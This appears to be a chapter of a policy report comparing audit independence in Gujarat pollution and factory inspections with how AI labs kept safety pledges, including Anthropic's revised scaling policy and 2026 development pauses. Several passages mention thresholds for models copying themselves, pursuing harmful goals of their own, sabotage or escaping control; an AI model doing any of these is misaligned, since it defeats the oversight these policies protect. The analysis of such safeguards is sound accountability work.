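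A weaker standard can do more good in total if it reaches enough people. A label that adds $20 a year to the income of each of 100,000 farmers provides twice as much as one that adds $100 for each of 10,000. But the weaker label can also draw customers away from the stronger one, since shoppers see similar words on both packets and the weaker one costs roasters less. Farmers also benefit less if certified supply grows faster than demand. *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (2015), by Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet, uses records from Guatemalan cooperatives to show that so many cooperatives had joined that each could sell only part of its crop on fair trade terms, and certification costs then used up most of the gain.

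Neither side had good figures when the argument began. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Problem with Fair Trade Coffee* reported that retailers complained that neither Fair Trade USA nor the international body had enough data to show an economic benefit to growers. The certifiers checked how companies traded but largely did not measure the effect on farmers' incomes.

### The Gujarat experiment

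Even a strict standard is of little use if auditors misreport what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best test of how to prevent this, a two-year collaboration with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured the plant's pollution and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits and AI labs do for many outside tests of their models. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.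 Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half for a new system and left the others under the old one. They changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work.
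- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so that the two systems could be compared. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, as the table shows.

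| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though the clustering in the table suggests that some false reporting continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest people.

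Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the final audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the limit was 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

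The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's record of threatening closure or cutting off electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest report. The average effect also depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when those readings are capped.

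The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe from the plant.

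They put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call both figures tentative. Two years may also be too short to show how people adapt, since plants could eventually start bribing the engineers who do the back-checks. The regulator found the results persuasive and introduced random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### Which auditors report more violations

Factory audits for clothing brands differ from pollution tests because auditors have to judge what they see and persuade workers to talk. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, so that lasting differences between factories would not affect the results. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

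Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, but it probably understates the problem. The same company did every audit in the sample, and brands nearly always decided which factories it would visit. The comparison therefore doesn't capture the effect of letting factories look for a more lenient audit company, which was a central fault of the old system in Gujarat.

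Results also varied with who was on the audit team. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, perhaps because that auditor had become friendly with the managers or kept looking for the same faults. Seven extra courses in auditing added about one reported violation, while postgraduate degrees made no clear difference. Teams with at least one woman reported 6–7% more violations than all-male teams. Interviewees said that many factories employ mainly women, who speak more openly to female auditors. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each further year of experience added less.

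Unlike in the Gujarat study, nobody went back to count the actual violations, so these figures can't show whether a team that reports more is more observant or just stricter about small faults. A factory's fourth audit found almost three fewer violations than its first, which could likewise mean that conditions had improved or that managers had learned how to prepare.

A companion study by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when auditors were highly trained and when the programme took a cooperative approach, especially when the two were combined. Factories also improved more when they were at greater risk of public exposure and their buyers were sensitive to it. Auditing can therefore be both cooperative and strict, provided that auditors still report what is wrong.

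### Features worth asking for

The strongest evidence supports having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. Changing only who pays is a weaker reform, because a company that picks its auditor can still reward leniency with repeat business. The fee must also cover the cost of the work, or auditors will skimp on it whoever pays them. The reform should include independent back-checks too, though these can be infrequent. In Gujarat, a one-in-five chance of a back-check, combined with the other changes, was enough to prevent most false reports.

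Training, rotation and bonuses for accuracy have more modest support. Rotation is a disadvantage when an auditor needs months to understand a complicated business, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments there. In Short and colleagues' data, unannounced audits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Ali Enterprises is still a good reason to use unannounced audits to check anything managers can stage for a day.

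None of these features makes a company act on the auditor's findings. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their power, and Bangladeshi factories made repairs because they would otherwise have lost their customers. An audit also needs a defined scope that includes the worst dangers, and a reader who can penalise the company for a bad result. Publishing the audit helps when that reader is a union, a customer or a court, because they can then see whether the company made the repairs.

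## How AI labs scored against their published pledges

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who could enter the plants they judged, outsiders usually have to check whether an AI lab has kept its promises by comparing them with what it has published since.

### Two early promises

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote in a blog post with a colleague that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security.

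In its new principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. But under the old list, an employee or a journalist could ask whether a particular contract was for a weapon. Under the new text, Google weighs likely benefits against foreseeable risks, and outsiders can rarely show that it weighed them wrongly.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team called Superalignment, which had four years to finish its work. Although the pledge included a number, it was hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI had not said how much computing power a fifth was or how it would spread the amount over the four years, and it published no figures afterwards. By the end of May 2024 both of Superalignment's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had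 struggled to get computing power. People familiar with its work told reporters that it never received anything near a fifth, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Without the departures, outsiders would probably not have learned that anything was wrong.

### Sixteen companies and the White House pledges

The fullest check of the 2023 White House pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and had to support each score with a quotation from a public source. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. For indicators about a particular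 model, the team used the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The average was 52% in the published conference paper, and other versions differ by a point or two. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

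Companies scored well on promises that also helped their sales. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. The highest average, 92%, was for marking images and audio as AI-generated, but it includes companies that made neither and received full marks by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The researchers looked for a description of security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of these three indicators, and eleven companies met none.

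A company could score zero for different reasons. Its security may have been poor, or it may have been good but kept secret because a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories had few weights to protect because they mainly built products on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public, so they could not separate these cases. They argue that a public promise should come with public evidence, and note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. The 17% is therefore only weak evidence about how well companies guarded their weights, though it is strong evidence that the public could not check this pledge.

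Asking the companies directly does not always help. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked signatories what they had done under each numbered commitment. Amazon's reply, *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th* (Schrantz, 2025), described how the company protects its customers' data but did not mention its model weights. Google answered that it kept its models within its own infrastructure, where it could apply a security framework it had designed.

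High scores can mislead too. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, yet in 2024 a whistleblower told the Washington Post, as quoted by Transformer, that the company had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI also received full marks for rewarding outsiders who report faults, although an independent researcher had told Transformer that its reward programme excluded problems with the models themselves. The company may have changed the programme by December. But the researchers also chose to score leniently, giving credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

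### The Seoul deadline

According to the UK government's announcement, 16 companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to say when the company would consider a risk intolerable and how it would keep risks below that point. If nothing could keep the risks low enough, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

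The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the companies after the deadline passed on 10 February. Ten of the 16 had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites the Midas Project's tracker and divides the ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft on the day of the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took six months to publish it.

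Wildeford was more favourable in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. He called it a milestone that every top company investing billions of dollars in AI was now covered by a voluntary commitment, and named the French company Mistral as missing. The two verdicts are compatible, because most of the largest developers had published a framework, but most of the frameworks were vague about when a risk would become intolerable.

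Four more companies joined after the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework by November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two of the eight separately because IBM had published a summary of its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The latest check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies. It reports that Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had still published no framework two years after promising one.

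The most public dispute involved Google, which had published its framework on time. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, free for anyone to use without publishing a safety report. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no report because the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release that advanced the state of the art. Google published a short report about a month after the release, without details of any outside testing.

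That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*). The company told TIME that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after it was released.

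The wording of the pledge allowed this argument. The letter, as published by PauseAI (2025), quotes promises of "public transparency" and of tests before deployment with outside evaluators "as appropriate". Google could say that it had been transparent eventually and that outside testing before release had not been appropriate. Still, "experimental" is a poor description of a model that anyone could use. The episode resembles what Boltanski and Chiapello call displacement, since Google kept its rule about safety reports but treated an important release as exempt.

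### What the frameworks commit companies to

A framework published on time can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its authors work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%.

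These scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which older industries took decades to develop. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The widest gap was in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors. Most said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and were often unclear about who would make the final decision. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

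Vague wording matters more now that laws refer to these frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had violated a promise to consider something. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, much as heavy penalties led some managers in Lyon and Maxwell's model to disclose nothing. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company's practices could be better or worse than its framework requires.

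### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, tries to cover companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside reviewers, mostly AI researchers and governance specialists, graded the companies on the US scale from A (4 points) to F (0), and the institute averaged their grades.

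| Company | Overall grade (points) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The index is inconsistent in two places. One passage gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for that grade. The summary also says that no company exceeded a C- for existential safety, which is true but makes the results look better than they were, since the best grade was a D+. This domain covers how well companies have prepared for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape control. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the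 three leading labs. Those labs outscored the others because they had done more research in this area and given more support to outside researchers.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the labs now make their restraint depend partly on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says on the Future of Life Institute website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the panel's joint finding, which concerns weaker promises and not plans for a particular release. Anyone can check the panel's finding by comparing successive versions of each framework, without relying on the grades.

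Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", while others praised its detailed thresholds and plans for outside review. An average of such judgments can stay high even when a company drops its most important promise.

Almost no company had an independent review of its own safety evaluations, and the reviewers considered outside testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind less independent because the labs offered them payment. Factory auditors in Gujarat were paid under a similar arrangement, and false reporting was widespread there, though nobody has measured whether payment has that effect in AI testing. Outside testing also came late at OpenAI, which disclosed that testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time, so the tests could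 not have prevented harm from that internal use.

In several other areas, companies' conduct fell short of their policies or public statements. Meta had a reasonable written policy for protecting whistleblowers, but it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public statements about risk with Google's lack of cooperation on policy. Google also deleted its weapons exclusion. Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use as well, and all four companies sought defence partnerships.

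### How far to trust the grades

The reviewers had wide discretion because the institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the institute kept individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a D+ reflects agreement or the average of a B and an F. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition may be partly due to changes in the method, since the institute had added indicators for military use and major safety incidents, and a new reviewer had joined the panel.

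Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relied heavily on what companies disclosed. It assumed that official statements were true because it could not verify them. For example, the index records that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, but the evidence for this is the company's own answer to a survey. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. A company that discloses little will tend to get a low grade whatever its practices are, and it can raise that grade by writing better documents without changing its practices.

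The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of the panel share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, though a company could reasonably decline to do either.

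Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because customers then add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to indicators that measure whether a company protects its safeguards from alteration, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may receive a document that the public cannot see.

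The index and the White House study both put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. Their agreement is weaker evidence because both drew largely on the same kind of public documents. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds little independent support, because its statement that companies have kept voluntary commitments inconsistently rests on a single study, apparently the one by Wang and colleagues.

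These methods can also miss a broken promise. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research at the end of 2024, about seven months after it had dissolved the Superalignment team. This followed their rules, because OpenAI had published such research and the White House pledge required nothing more specific. They did not score OpenAI's promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power, and OpenAI had published nothing that would have let them check it.

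## The promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause is easier to trace than OpenAI's promise of computing power, because Anthropic published every version of the policy that contained it. There were nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Over the first four, the company gave itself more discretion about when it had to pause, and in the fifth it removed the general duty to pause.

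### How the 2023 promise worked

Under the original policy, if a model became dangerous in a specified way, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards ready before going further. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It put its models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave an attacker little real help. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

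Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mostly security against theft of the model's weights, had to be ready before Anthropic continued training a model at that level. Deployment measures, such as misuse filters and red-teaming by experts, had to be ready before anyone used the model, including the company's own staff.

A model can pass a danger level during training, between two tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It also set the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin before the level it was worried about. If the danger began at 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that didn't trigger the test at 99 units would next be tested at 396, and would trigger that test before it reached 600.

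If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If the test was too cautious, staff had to write a better one and amend the policy before they resumed. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff had to lock down access to the weights, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

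The 2023 text gave Anthropic little scope to cite competitors' progress as a reason for loosening its rules. It could loosen them in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but it would have to consult governments first and explain itself publicly as far as possible. In a footnote, the company said that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models already did, and gave avoiding a "race to the bottom" as its reason.

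### More discretion, 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the commitment to pause but changed what would trigger it. Anthropic no longer named the decisive tests in advance, and its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. The company also dropped the sixfold margin, because it could not measure one reliably, and extended the longest interval between rounds of testing from three months to six.

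A review of the first year had found some lapses, which Anthropic published. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal, which is plausible, and few companies publish their own lapses. But it responded by allowing more time for tests and no longer requiring the margin.

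Version 2.0 also made the exception for competitors much broader, no longer requiring a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

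Anthropic made two smaller changes just before the rules first took effect. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before it had models at the level below. On 14 May it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that hold the weights. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. This may be right, but Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet shortly before it put the ASL-3 safeguards into use that same month.

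Under version 2.2 of the policy, if the security required for a model wasn't ready, Anthropic still had to stop training any model at least as capable. Before a pause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker substitutes for that security if they gave the same assurance. The two also decided whether a model had reached a threshold.

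That decision was becoming harder. Under one threshold, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

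### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should take. It moved much of what it had required of itself into the second category.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay required only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
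| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required for ASL-3 models | Maintain or improve the existing ones |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level, never fully defined | Recommendation to the industry |
| Models that can do AI research | Documented safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Safety goals, at a higher threshold |
| Public reporting | Test results and summaries | Full risk report every three to six months |

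The main additions concern openness. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's safety goals, which the company describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to report on its progress and to try not to weaken goals merely because it is going to miss them. In April it announced that it had achieved two of them, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are easier than making a model secure, although Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects.

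Risk Reports are more substantial. They cover released models and some that only Anthropic's staff use, and they must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, its board and the trust that oversees its mission must both approve the report. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that explained such decisions in a structured way.

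Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's executives and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. The reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company, and they are allowed to publish their criticism. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

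Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. That month Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause when no rule required it, and the text now says it "would strongly consider" doing so. From July, Anthropic had to give the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance, who receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic explained that some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. But the employees who can read the full report are also best placed to object to it.

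The July version, 3.4, also defines "highly capable" more exactly. One way Anthropic can meet the definition is if its AI progress runs at double the expected rate and double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, with automation a plausible cause. Anthropic decides whether it has met the definition. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November METR, given access to the company's data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI itself. That estimate is close to the definition but doesn't clearly meet it, because METR measured one kind of task against one earlier year.

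### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had produced ambiguous results. By 2026 it could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly, and in Washington competitiveness had taken priority over safety. Third, one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

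Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and wrote that they were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, give legislators something to copy and build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause across the industry was never a main goal, he wrote. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years, and thought this would be a mistake if others carried on.

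He does credit the old policy with changing what the company did. Filters against weapons questions slowed the products, annoyed some customers, and required work from many departments with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made the filters as strong without something like the policy, though he is less sure they deserved so much effort. He also worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights distracted from routine security. He is defending his own work, but he concedes more than the company did in its announcement.

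The old rules also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model hadn't reached a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty should make Anthropic more candid in its risk assessments, but it also lets the company admit to a serious risk without pausing.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

The case against Anthropic rests largely on its own earlier statements. In 2023 it announced that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" if safety work fell behind. It told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It had also considered the problem of dangerous rivals and rejected it as an excuse. Competition was no surprise in 2026, and a promise to hold back means little if it lapses when competitors don't hold back.

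Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others didn't match them. The board could amend the policy from the start, but the claim about warnings is too strong, because the 2023 exception was for an extreme emergency and the broad exception came a year later. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

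There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained a model in breach of the pause rule while the rule was in force. In February it withdrew the promise through the procedure it had set out, explained why and published the new text. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise rather than breaking it, but this damaged its credibility in much the same way. Anyone who had relied on the promise learned that Anthropic would reconsider it once compliance looked very burdensome.

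Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the change but became more favourable after studying it. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, and had never thought a pause was likely. They still see drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world, which a risk report is not, and other labs might follow Anthropic in dropping the promise without adopting the new reporting.

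Their argument for honesty is sound, but using the exception would have been more informative than they acknowledge. METR, which proposed such exceptions in 2023, wanted any company that used one to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, which would be very hard for a chief executive to say. Anthropic could also have kept a larger number of modest but firm promises, as Williams and Freund suggest, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it released its most capable models.

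### When safeguards depend on competitors

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before going on. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

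OpenAI and Google DeepMind had clauses about competitors before this rewrite. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerously capable model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind left itself more freedom in its February 2025 framework by presenting its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warning that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

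OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless a competitor's conduct gives it grounds to lower them, and the company must tell the public if it lowers them. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead started with a lower level of safeguards and promised to raise it if the company is well ahead or its competitors are careful. Google DeepMind's clause is the hardest to check because the company doesn't have to point to a specific event or announce that it is relying on the clause.

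One reckless developer could release OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from their strictest promises. If the three had comparable models a few months apart and a fourth lab released one with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards, provided it met its conditions for doing so. Google DeepMind could decide that the industry had not adopted similar protections. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, since it would not be clearly ahead and not all its competitors would be careful.

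This is close to the actual market. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's duty to delay when it leads will seldom apply. The company also concedes it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. To put the other duty into effect, a lab would need to know a good deal about its competitors' safeguards, and competitors publish little about them.

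### Pauses and petitions in the summer of 2026

The most disruptive restrictions of the summer came from the US government. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). The companies could not lift these restrictions themselves, and because officials had published few rules, they had little chance to plan for them.

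OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in was milder. Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that the company had published details of the pause and of additional security controls by mid-August. OpenAI chose to pause and decided when to resume. Because the incident had affected another company, OpenAI had to respond in some way. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about a danger that only its own staff knew of.

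In their July petition, lab employees asked for the tools to pace AI development, not for a slowdown itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country or worldwide. Fortune called the petition careful and slightly vague. The companies gave up nothing at the time by endorsing it, but their endorsement made it harder for them to argue later that slowing down was unthinkable, which could help legislators.

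In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a three-part plan. As he later summarised it, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic could carry out only the first part alone, and promised to do so without waiting for others. The other two parts need governments, and Amodei could recommend them without any direct sacrifice by his company.

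### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay had already begun when Amodei announced it. He said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision, and the delay would continue if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

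Lotz reports that Anthropic had paused model launches as well as adopting the 14-day wait before using new models for research. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from training and running models to alignment and related projects. Their reassignment may be the most expensive of these measures in the long run if they stay there, since the labs compete hard for such people.

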